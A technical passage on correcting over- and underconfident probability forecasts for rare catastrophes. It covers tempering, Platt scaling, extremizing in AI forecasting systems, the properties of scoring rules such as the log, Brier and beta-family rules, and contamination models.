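Machine-learning researchers call T the temperature and choose it using examples with known answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this the simplest and most effective way to correct an overconfident model after training. Tempering never changes the ranking of the forecasts, so it can't make a forecaster better or worse at telling which of two risks is larger.

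Platt scaling is slightly more general:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A slope a below 1 pulls forecasts together, and a slope above 1 pushes them apart. The intercept b multiplies all the odds by the same factor, eᵇ. Tempering is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, chooses a and b to minimise log loss on forecasts with known outcomes.

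### What tempering does to very small probabilities

Dividing the log-odds by T is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. For small probabilities the odds almost equal the probability, so

m ≈ p^(1/T)

At T = 1.2, an estimate of one in a million (10⁻⁶) becomes about one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), and at T = 2 it becomes about one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The correction is larger for smaller estimates. T = 2 multiplies 1% by about nine and one in a million by about a thousand. This makes sense if the forecaster exaggerates all her evidence by the same proportion, because a lower estimate takes more evidence to reach and so contains more exaggeration.

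| Original estimate | T = 1.2 | T = 2 | T = 2, centred on 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13.8% | 25% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.32% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |

At T = 2, tempering leaves one in a million and one in a billion a factor of about 32 apart, so a reader can still distinguish them after rounding. Mixing with 1/2 at ε = 1% left them 0.02% apart. But tempering distorts the absolute difference between them, which mixing almost preserved. If the developer is choosing between two safeguards with these risks, the better one lowers the risk by about one in a million compared with the other. After tempering, that reduction appears to be about one in 1,000, so the developer might pay nearly a thousand times too much for it.

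Tempering also sets no minimum probability, unlike uniform mixing. It roughly divides the log penalty for a confident error by T, so at T = 2 the penalty for a forecast of one in a million falls from 13.8 nats to 6.9. At the same T, a forecast of 10⁻²⁰ still risks a penalty of 23 nats, and a forecast of zero still risks an infinite one, because log-odds of minus infinity stay infinite when halved. A system that sometimes produces zeros therefore needs a little mixing or clipping as well.

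Tempering, like mixing, helps only if the forecaster is overconfident enough. For an estimate of one in a million, T = 2 improves the expected log score if the true probability is above about 1 in 6,900. For T = 1.2, the threshold is about 1 in 256,000.

Tempering has an advantage over mixing in risk models that multiply the probabilities of several steps. The result depends much less on whether the correction comes before or after the multiplication, because a power of a product is the product of the powers. For example, five steps at 1% each multiply to 1 in 10 billion. Tempering that product at T = 2 gives 10 in a million, and tempering each step first gives about 6 in a million.

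### The choice of centre

Plain tempering treats 50% as the safe answer, which is a strange default for a catastrophe. The forecaster can choose another centre, with log-odds c, and shrink the distance to it instead:

new log-odds = c + (old log-odds − c)/T

At T = 2, the result is halfway between the estimate and the centre in log-odds. With a centre of 1 in 10,000, an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 becomes 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the probability that plain tempering gives.

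Tempering toward a centre also lowers estimates above the centre, so it can correct overestimates. For the rare events in *ForecastBench-Sim*'s simulated cities, tempering a 30% forecast toward the true average of 1.5% at T = 2 lowers it to 7.5%. Mixing barely lowered it, and plain tempering would have raised it to 40%.

A base rate also helps because plain tempering gives different results depending on how outcomes are divided. With several outcomes, plain tempering raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe one chance in a million and then splits it into 100 equally likely kinds. At T = 2, each kind goes from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 10,000, and together they make up about 1%, ten times as much as without the split. If she instead tempers toward a base rate and splits the base rate in the same way, splitting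 doesn't change the total.

Platt scaling also has a centre, which the fitting data determine and nobody chooses directly. The centre is the forecast that scaling leaves unchanged, with log-odds of b/(1 − a). When a is below 1, all other forecasts move toward it.

Murphy describes a way to set both the centre and the strength of the pull for each question. His system answers every question several times, and the centre is a market price or the base rate for that kind of question. Let K be the number of answers, σ² the variance of their log-odds, and τ² the variance of the right log-odds around the centre. The combined forecast then keeps this share of its distance from the centre:

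1/T = Kτ²/(Kτ² + σ²)

Suppose there are five answers, τ² = 1, the average answer is one in a million and the centre is 1 in 10,000. A variance of 5 among the answers gives T = 2 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000, while a variance of 0.25 gives T = 1.05 and a forecast of about 1.2 in a million. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but five runs of one model may agree only because they share a mistake. When Murphy tested a simpler version of this rule, the settings that best predicted held-out questions used no shrinkage.

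The centre can't be a probability of zero, because its log-odds would be minus infinity and tempering toward it would turn every estimate into zero. Murphy's table of base rates shows 0.00 for questions about tenfold spikes in armed conflict, which would cause this problem if the rate were exactly zero. The centre for events that have never happened should therefore come from a method that gives a nonzero probability, such as Laplace's rule.

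### Systems that push forecasts outward

Some of today's forecasting systems extremize instead. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervisor agent then looks into their disagreements. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3, about 1.73. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed this number in 2022 for combining experts' forecasts, and Alur and colleagues used it to avoid fitting a slope to their own test.

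They extremize because they find that language models hedge toward 50%, probably as a result of training on human feedback. For example, OpenAI's o3 model was asked for the probability that César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, from which the model estimated a 0.13% chance of it being broken in any given week. It still answered 97%, explaining in its reasoning that it was hedging against unknowns. The record survived. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 would have cut the chance of a new record from 3% to 0.24%, which might have been too low, since the month included the Paris Olympics.

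On a set of questions from July 2024, extremizing lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions, which scored best with a slope of 1.72.

The side effect is that small probabilities become much smaller. A forecast of 1% has log-odds of −4.595, and

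−4.595 × 1.732 = −7.96

which is a probability of 0.035%. Under the Brier score, the change helps only if the true probability is closer to 0.035% than to 1%, meaning below about 0.52%. Under the log score it must be below about 0.29%. If the event does happen, the log penalty is 8.0 nats instead of 4.6.

The test could hardly have detected this harm. If the system's 1% forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, extremizing them would have added an expected Brier loss of only 0.00009 each, compared with an average gain of 0.0064 over all questions. The best slope for the system in hindsight was 2.27, which improved its Brier score only modestly more than √3 did. But that slope turns 1% into 0.003%, about a twelfth of what √3 gives.

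### Systems that pull forecasts inward

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. Its system, InfoDelphi, gives three AI agents some shared documents and some that only one of them sees. The agents exchange arguments, and the system averages their forecasts and pulls the average toward 30%. It halves the distance from 30% if the average is above that level and reduces the distance by a fifth if the average is below it.

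This shrinking improved InfoDelphi's Brier score from 0.1647 to 0.1575 on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.2212 to 0.2006 on 231 questions from a benchmark called FutureX. Li and colleagues chose the settings using the Polymarket questions, so the FutureX result is the better test. They then applied the same settings to nine other forecasting methods, and all nine improved on both sets. One was a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, whose score on the Polymarket questions improved from 0.1897 to 0.1651. (Their description of the rebuilt system does not include the √3 step.)

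The two studies probably reached different results because their forecasters differed in skill. Extremizing helps when most forecasts are already on the right side of 50%, as Alur and colleagues point out, and otherwise makes errors worse. Alur and colleagues' system mainly used o3 and could search for more evidence. Li and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and gave it at most 20 documents per question. Before their forecasts were shrunk, none of the nine other methods beat a forecaster who gave every question the base rate (23% on the Polymarket questions and 36% on FutureX), so pulling those forecasts toward something close to the base rate was likely to help.

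InfoDelphi's result does little to support raising tiny probabilities. Its rule works on probabilities instead of log-odds, so below 30% it is equivalent to mixing in a base rate of 30% at ε = 20%. This raises a forecast of one in a million to 6%, the lowest value the rule can produce. Most of the benefit came from lowering the high forecasts. When Li and colleagues left forecasts below 30% unchanged, the Polymarket score improved further, from 0.1575 to 0.1558. The FutureX score worsened from 0.2006 to 0.2030, but nearly nine-tenths of the gain remained.

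They also tested the rule at other base rates by reweighting the questions and estimating the centre from 30 of them. It helped at every base rate from 10% to 90%. For rarer events, 30 questions would often be too few. If events happen 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 happens, which would put the centre at a probability of zero.

Murphy's system fits one slope and one intercept to all questions, plus an offset for each source to allow for differences between kinds of questions. A penalty keeps the offsets small. Murphy reports that the model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. An offset multiplies all the odds for one source by the same factor. But because the sources share a slope, the system can't pull one source's high and low forecasts together while pushing another's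 apart.

The correction produced no statistically clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in Murphy's tests. It had produced small gains in earlier runs with Kimi K2.5. Even these results may be slightly optimistic, because the data used to fit the correction could include the same questions as the test set with different deadlines.

### Why a fitted slope may fail at one in a million

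Li and colleagues also fitted ordinary Platt scaling to InfoDelphi's forecasts, separately for each set of questions. The fitted centres, calculated as b/(1 − a), are 24% for the Polymarket questions and 34% for FutureX, close to the base rates of the two sets, and the slopes also differ. The table shows how each fit would change two estimates, with the AIA Forecaster's fixed slope for comparison.

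| Correction | Slope | Intercept | 10% becomes | 1 in 1,000,000 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to Polymarket questions | 0.562 | −0.508 | 15% | 1 in 3,900 |
| Fitted to FutureX questions | 0.379 | −0.408 | 22% | 1 in 280 |
| AIA Forecaster | 1.732 | 0 | 2.2% | 1 in 25 billion |

The two fitted corrections for the same system give similar results at 10%, but their results differ by a factor of 14 at one in a million. Nobody designed any of these corrections for such small probabilities, and the table shows what could happen if a risk assessor applied one to them.

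The effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance from the middle. If the slope is off by 0.05, the odds for an estimate of 10% change by about 12%, but the odds for one in a million change by a factor of two. The forecasts used for fitting are mostly moderate, and some systems exclude extreme ones. Murphy's system, for example, clips the language model's submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so those forecasts provide no direct evidence of how the model behaves at 0.1%.

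Even for ordinary questions, a slope fitted on one set doesn't always work well on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted the slope on another benchmark, the Brier score was 0.1104, better than with no correction but worse than the 0.1076 from using √3. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of Platt scaling that starts from the probability instead of its log-odds, fitted to questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus. On later questions from those two sites, this method cut Claude Sonnet 4's average calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. On questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, it worsened Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251.

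A more basic problem is that the straight line is an assumption. Psychologists use the same form to describe how people misjudge probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), for instance, applies it to people's judgements of whether a cell is a blast cell (an immature blood cell). A straight line can describe moderate judgements well and still be wrong far outside their range, because the errors there may have different causes. Giving the news too much weight may explain errors around 30%, but errors around one in a million may come from a broken risk model or a missing scenario.

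The source of a small probability can also matter more than its size. Tempering at T = 2 would wrongly raise a ticket's chance of winning a lottery with 100 million tickets from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. A guess of 1 in 100 million about a new technology might need that correction or a larger one, so no single slope can be right for both cases.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that a single fit assumes the same errors throughout a task, and instead fits a separate correction to each cluster of similar cases. Rare catastrophes seldom provide enough data for even one fit. Suppose a forecaster often gives a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If T = 2 were the right correction, the true rate would be 1 in 1,000, and by the 3/n rule, ruling that out would take about 3,000 such forecasts without an event. Ruling out T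 = 1.2, which implies a true rate of 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000.

### Tempering the evidence

The same idea can apply to evidence before it becomes a forecast. In Bayesian reasoning, a forecaster starts from a prior probability and updates it with each new piece of evidence. On the log-odds scale she simply adds the weight of each piece, which is the logarithm of how much likelier that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A tempered posterior multiplies these weights by a number β below 1:

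new log-odds = prior log-odds + β × (total weight of the evidence)

This is tempering with the prior as the centre and T = 1/β. Suppose the prior is 1%, and safety tests seem to cut the odds by a factor of 10,000, to about 1 in a million. With β = 1/2, the tests cut the odds by a factor of only 100, to about 1 in 10,000. One reason to do this is that evidence often overlaps. If five reports all rely on the same experiment, counting each in full counts the experiment five times, and β = 1/5 would correct for that.

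Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how large β should be for language models. They gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers compared the size of each update with how much the actual odds of the hypothesis being true differed after updates of that size.

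Every model overreacted. The right β ranged from 0.13 for an untrained version of Qwen3 to 0.89 for a version trained with a proper scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell in between. At β = 0.13, the safety tests in the example above would lower the risk only from 1% to about 1 in 330.

The untrained models' probabilities were also too low on average, which a slope alone would not fix. Platt scaling, which can also shift the average, brought their calibration close to that of the trained models but could not improve their ranking of the hypotheses.

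In a separate test, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. It kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three fields would have given. But they had selected the hypotheses so that half in each field were true, and they suggest this may explain why calibration carried over. A risk assessor who used one of these values of β for a one-in-a-million event would be applying it to a very different base rate.

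## Scoring rules that cap the penalty for a confident error

Another response to confident errors is to use a scoring rule that limits the penalty for any one error, which leaves the forecast unchanged, unlike mixing and tempering. The Brier score caps the penalty at 1 for a yes-or-no event, while the log score has no cap.

Capping the penalty keeps one surprise from dominating a forecaster's score, but it doesn't necessarily protect the people who rely on the forecast. Suppose Carol and Dan answer 500 questions, and under the log score Carol beats Dan by 0.01 nats on each of the first 499, or about 5 nats in total. On the last question she gives one chance in a million to an event that Dan gives 1%, and it happens. She loses 9.2 nats to Dan on that question and finishes behind him overall, whereas under the Brier score she would lose only 0.02 to him on it.

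If the outcome was recorded wrongly, Carol didn't deserve her log score penalty, and a cap would have been fairer. But if she often says "one in a million" about events that happen 1% of the time, she is dangerously overconfident, and the log score penalizes that far more than the Brier score does.

A cap also gives forecasters less reason to avoid confident errors. Suppose a company docks its forecasters $1,000 for each point of expected penalty. Saying one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand then costs an extra tenth of a cent under the Brier score and $5.91 under the log score. Saying 40% when the truth is 50% costs an extra $10 and $20, respectively. A forecaster paid by the Brier score therefore has far more reason to work on questions near 50% than on rare catastrophes.

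The same thing happens when a model is trained with a scoring rule. Many models produce log-odds, and training adjusts these in proportion to the slope of the penalty with respect to the log-odds. If an event happens after a forecast of p, the slope is −(1 − p) for the log score and −2p(1 − p)² for the Brier score. At one in a million, that is almost −1 for the log score and −0.000002 for the Brier score. With the Brier score, the event barely disturbs the training run, but the model learns almost nothing from it. The log score's penalty is unlimited, but it needn't cause an unlimited adjustment because its slope is never steeper than 1.

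### How the two rules rank earthquake forecasts

Earthquake forecasters have to choose between the Brier score and the log score. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares them at a true probability of 1 in 1,000, similar to one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. A forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty under the log score, but under the Brier score it does better on average than any forecast above 2 in 1,000.

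They also took a real five-year forecast for Italy, divided into 8,993 map cells, and treated its probabilities as the truth. They scored copies of the forecast, each with all its probabilities multiplied by a single number. The Brier score ranked a copy with probabilities 1,000 times too low above one with probabilities four times too high, while the log score ranked them the other way around.

The reason is easy to see for small probabilities. If the forecast is m times the true probability q, the excess losses are approximately

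Brier: (m − 1)²q²

Log: (m − 1 − ln m)q

Under the Brier score, the low copy (m = 0.001) loses about q² and the high copy (m = 4) loses 9q². No underestimate can lose more than q². Under the log score, the low copy loses 5.9q and the high copy loses 1.6q. The low copy's penalty is still fairly light, only about as large as the penalty for a copy nine times too high.

The log score is also somewhat more likely to detect a forecast that is too low. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and compared the correct forecast with one that was three times too low. They named a winner only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The log score would identify the correct forecast 30% of the time and the Brier score 21% of the time. In nearly all other cases, neither forecast would win. When the lower forecast was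 correct, the two rules did equally well.

They suggest that the log score may suit a public alarm system, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous. This reasoning favours the log score or a stricter rule for catastrophic risks.

### Scoring rules as weights on thresholds

The two rules differ in how much weight they give to different decisions. Suppose a developer will buy a safeguard if the probability of an accident is above a threshold t, where t is the safeguard's cost divided by the accident's cost. If the true probability q is above t but the forecast p is below it, the developer wrongly goes without the safeguard and loses q − t on average, in units of the accident's cost. A proper scoring rule adds up these losses over all the thresholds between p and q, giving each threshold a weight w(t):

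excess loss = ∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, w(t) = 2. Thresholds between one in a million and one in a thousand make up only 0.1% of the range from 0 to 1, so errors there add little to the score. For the log score, the weight is w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 1,000 at a threshold of one in a thousand and a million at one in a million.

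The beta family includes both rules. Its weights are

w(t) = tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹

Setting a and b to 1 gives the Brier score (apart from a factor of 2), and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If an event happens after a forecast of 0, the penalty is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from 0 to 1, which is finite whenever a is above 0. Likewise, the penalty for a forecast of 1 if the event does not happen is finite whenever b is above 0, so every member of the family with both a and b above 0 caps the penalty.

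The table compares five members, scaled so that each rule's penalty for saying 40% when the true probability is 50% equals 1.

| Rule | a | b | Penalty if an event happens after a forecast of zero | Excess loss of "1 in 1,000,000" when the truth is 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log score | 0 | 0 | No limit | 0.29 |
| Close to the log score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 556 | 0.12 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 155 | 0.004 |
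| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Beta(2,4) | 2 | 4 | 85 | 0.0000004 |

A cap by itself does little harm. The rule with a and b at 0.1 has a finite penalty, but its excess loss for the thousandfold error is still 40% of the log score's. A rule loses the protection when it puts little weight on probabilities near zero. The Brier score's cap is about a sixth as high as the cap with a and b at 0.1, but its excess loss for the thousandfold error is more than a thousand times smaller.

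Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the family to grade AI agents that estimate their chance of success after each step of a task. They report results for the log score, the Brier score and Beta(2,4), which gives the most weight to thresholds around 25% and almost none to those near zero. That weighting may be reasonable for tasks that agents often fail, but it would be a poor way to grade forecasts of catastrophes.

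One of their experiments shows how large the penalty can get under the log score, which has no cap. Google's Gemma 4 31B stated its confidence during 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents, and its answers were mostly near 90%, 95% or 100%. Platt scaling improved the average log score by 5.67 nats but barely changed how well the answers separated successes from failures. The Brier score could not have improved by more than 1. A 95% answer adds a penalty of only 3.0 nats if the task fails, so such a high average penalty requires many answers much closer to 100%. The exact size of the improvement therefore probably depends on how close to 100% the calculation allows a forecast to be.

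A cap is also useful when some outcomes are unknown. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 tasks that Raghu and colleagues analysed reached the step limit without a known result. Counting them as failures lowered the average log score of one overconfident set of estimates by 2.07 nats. A capped rule would have reduced the effect of that assumption on the score.

### Why a floor under the log score rewards a forecast of zero

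A simpler way to make the log score finite is to set a floor δ for the probability inside the logarithm. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, as in Forecast-Dojo, the penalty never exceeds about 6.9 nats. But the floor gives a forecast of zero an unfair advantage. A forecaster who says zero gets the same penalty as one who says 1 in 1,000 if the event happens, and no penalty if it doesn't.

To see when this makes lying worthwhile, suppose the true probability is q, and write the scores so that higher is better. A forecast of zero has an expected score of q ln δ. If q is above the floor, the honest forecast has an expected score of

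q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) ≈ q ln q − q

Zero is therefore better if q ln δ > q ln q − q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives ln(q/δ) < 1, or

q < 2.7δ

where 2.7 is the number e. If q is below the floor, zero is always better. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster does best to report zero whenever her true probability is below about 0.27%. An expert who agreed with the 2026 panel's median of 0.08% for an AI catastrophe under slow progress would get her best expected score by calling it impossible.

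*AlphaBet* proves this for probabilities below the floor. There, forecasting zero instead of the true probability q improves the expected score by −(1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is approximately q. When q is 1 in 2,000, the gain is only 0.0005 nats per question, but the forecaster gets it on almost every question, so a model in training might well learn to forecast zero.

Evaluators can remove the incentive to report too low a number by clipping the forecast at the floor before they score either outcome. However, forecasters then gain nothing by distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million. This rule gives thresholds above the floor the same weights as the log score and gives thresholds below it zero weight.

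Building uniform mixing into the score has a similar flaw. With ε = 1%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% would report about 0.5%, because the mixing will raise it to 1%. If she believes the probability is below 0.5%, she would report zero.

The parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists have used, is another capped score with this fault. Forecasters bet on whether an earthquake will happen, and those who gave the actual outcome a higher probability than average take money from the others. Each forecaster can lose at most her stake of 1. Serafini and colleagues show that the score is improper when three or more forecasters compete, or when each forecaster plays separately against a fixed reference forecast. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the reference forecast is 4 in 1,000, an honest forecaster wins 0.0009 per bet on average, but one who forecasts zero wins 0.0010.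 In a test with 10,000 cells and a reference forecast of 5 in 1,000, a forecast of one third the true probability would score higher than the correct forecast 33% of the time and almost never score lower.

### Training a forecaster with a capped score

*AlphaBet* trains a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search the news and make forecasts, and rewards it for their accuracy. In the main experiments, the reward is the negative Brier score, which is proper without a floor. This version of the score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so the reward ranges from −2 to 0.

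Training improved the model's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626. Its log score also improved, from an average of 0.73 nats behind the crowd's forecasts to 0.40 behind. On ordinary questions, then, training with a capped reward did not make confident errors worse overall.

The questions came from Polymarket and provide little evidence about very rare events, for which this reward is weak. If an event happens, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores only 0.004 higher than a forecast of 1 in a million. The two forecasts would score the same under the floored log score and differ by 6.9 under the ordinary log score.

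Rescaling rewards during training can also make a model overconfident, even if the scoring rule is proper. In the training method that *AlphaBet* adapts, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. The standard version then divides the differences by their standard deviation, so that groups with widely spread scores don't dominate. Like a cap, this limits the influence of a surprise. The analysis in *AlphaBet* shows that, with large groups, the division changes the forecast that training aims for. For a yes-or-no event the result is approximately

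target odds = true odds × (spread of scores if the event doesn't happen / spread if it does)

Suppose the true probability is 1% and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 1%. Under both the Brier score and the log score, a small difference between forecasts changes the score 99 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Training would therefore push the model from a correct forecast toward odds of 1/99 × 1/99, or about 1 in 9,800, which is about a hundred times too low.

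The experimental results match the direction of this calculation. With the division, both the Brier score and the log score got steadily worse during training, mainly because the forecasts became too extreme. The share of questions on which the answer the model rated most likely was right hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* leaves the division out.

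### A rule that makes underestimates cost more

Some methods of estimating rare outputs return zero, so Parulekar and Liu designed a scoring rule that can still compare them. They knew the true probabilities approximately from billions of test runs. The usual measure in this field, the Itakura–Saito loss, is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 for a true probability q and an estimate p, so it is infinite when p is zero. An earlier study avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in real use.

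Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss gives each threshold the weight

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α)

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the weight finite at zero and is unrelated to mixing. A larger α concentrates the weight on lower thresholds, so the penalty for underestimates grows relative to the penalty for overestimates. With no shift (ε = 0) and α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor m carry equal penalties. The table shows how the balance changes for smaller and larger α.

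| α | Equivalent rule for small probabilities | Cost of a tenfold underestimate relative to a tenfold overestimate | The same for thousandfold errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Brier | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | Log | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 4.8 | 168 |
| 3 | None | 100 | 1,000,000 |

A user can choose α by deciding how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate of the same size. If a tenfold underestimate should receive 100 times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate, α is 3. The user also has to specify the size of the error, because the ratio between the two penalties always shrinks toward 1 for very small errors.

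Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The last range allows many false alarms, perhaps too many. At α = 3, with the loss scaled to treat all true probabilities alike, overestimating by a factor of m gives a loss of (1 − 1/m)²/2, which is always below 0.5. Underestimating by the same factor gives a loss of (m − 1)²/2, which reaches 0.5 when m is 2. A method that is three times too high half the time and three times too low the other half has an average loss of 1.1. A method that assigns 50% to every question has a loss below 0.5, so it scores better even though it doesn't distinguish one risk from another.

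The shift ε sets the penalty for an estimate of zero, which is about the penalty that an estimate of ε would have received without the shift. A smaller ε therefore means a harsher penalty. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu used an ε of 3.5 in a trillion. With that setting, when the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 1,065, while an estimate of one in a billion has a loss of about 59. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the methods that often return zero changed greatly, but the comparison between the two best methods was stable over nearly the whole range.

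The loss also has to combine events with very different probabilities. When an estimate is wrong by a given factor, the basic loss is proportional to q^(2 − α), so Parulekar and Liu multiply it by q^(α − 2 − γ). A tenfold error then counts about the same for every event if γ = 0, and ten times as much for an event ten times rarer if γ = 1.

They point out that these multipliers don't depend on the estimates, so the correct estimates still get the best possible total, though this assumes that the forecaster can know the true probability. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Her overall probability that the event will happen is about 1 in 2,000. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the multiplier is 1/√q, which counts the case of 1 in a million about 32 times as heavily as the other. The estimate with the best expected score is the average weighted by these multipliers,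 which is about 1 in 32,000. The neutral setting therefore rewards her for reporting about a sixteenth of the probability she believes. This problem disappears when α = 2 + γ, because every event then has the same multiplier.

### The best method changed with α

Parulekar and Liu tested four estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input text. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens that the model produces with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and compared the methods' estimates with the tokens' frequencies in about 4.3 billion runs.

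Two of the methods often returned zero and did badly at both settings. The two competitive methods were QLD, which usually estimates too high, and the paper's own method, GA-AMLS, which is less biased but sometimes estimates far too low. The table gives their average losses with γ = 0.

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
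| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input. At α = 2, QLD had the lower loss in all 24. The estimates were the same, so the reversal came entirely from the change in the scoring rule. QLD tends to overestimate, which became an advantage when underestimates were penalised more heavily. Anyone who compares methods this way should therefore choose α before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the value that favours the method they prefer.

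At α = 2, a single kind of input can also dominate the average loss, which is the problem caps are supposed to solve. In the two-layer model, one of the eight kinds of input accounts for over 90% of each method's total loss, so the size of QLD's lead there depends mostly on how the methods handled that kind.

Some of the true probabilities are uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured frequency a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5 and γ = 0. It still beat QLD when they raised γ to give the rarest remaining tokens more weight.

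### When nobody knows the true probability

These comparisons require at least approximate true probabilities, which nobody has for a real catastrophe. We can observe only whether the catastrophe happened, and so far it almost never has.

A rule with a high α can also grade forecasts against outcomes, but then a single event dominates the result. For α = 2 and a negligible shift, the penalty (apart from a constant) is

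1/p + ln p if the event happens

ln p if it doesn't

If an event happens after a forecast of one in a million, the penalty under this rule is about a million, compared with 13.8 under the log score and 1 under the Brier score. This strongly discourages overconfidence, but a single mistake in the record could decide the whole comparison between forecasters. Until an event happens, the lowest forecast still scores best, as it does under the other two rules.

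A developer could instead choose an estimation method by testing on events common enough to count, but the method that does best on those may not do best on rarer events. In the small models with two and four layers, QLD had the lower loss at α = 1.5 among tokens with probabilities above about 1 in 2 million, while GA-AMLS did better among the rarer tokens.

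## Contamination models and the treatment of outliers

Any record of past events may contain mistakes, or cases that the forecaster's model was never meant to cover. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple way to describe such data. A share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the assumed distribution P, and the remaining share ε comes from another distribution Q, about which the statistician knows nothing:

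(1 − ε)P + εQ

In the contamination model, most of the data come from a distribution P and the rest come from another distribution, Q. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong, often uses this model to ask how well one can estimate P despite the data from Q.

The formula also applies to a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p, but her model doesn't apply in a share ε of cases. In those cases the event could have any probability from 0 to 1, so its overall probability lies somewhere between

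(1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε

If p is one in a million and ε is 1%, the interval runs from about one in a million to about 1%. In uniform mixing, the event has a 50% chance under Q, so the result is the midpoint, 0.5%. Mixing with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 2 in a million, very near the bottom of the interval. The contamination model by itself gives no reason to prefer either result.

### Reporting the whole interval

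Some statisticians would report only the interval, an approach called imprecise probability. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) describes a forecaster who keeps a set of distributions. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives it. She might keep a set because she had no time to settle on an exact number, her experts disagree, or she has left part of the problem out of her model.

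New evidence updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, but for a yes-or-no event, only the two ends of the probability interval need updating. Suppose a warning sign appears that is 100 times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. The interval from 1 in a million to 1% then becomes 1 in 10,000 to about 50%.

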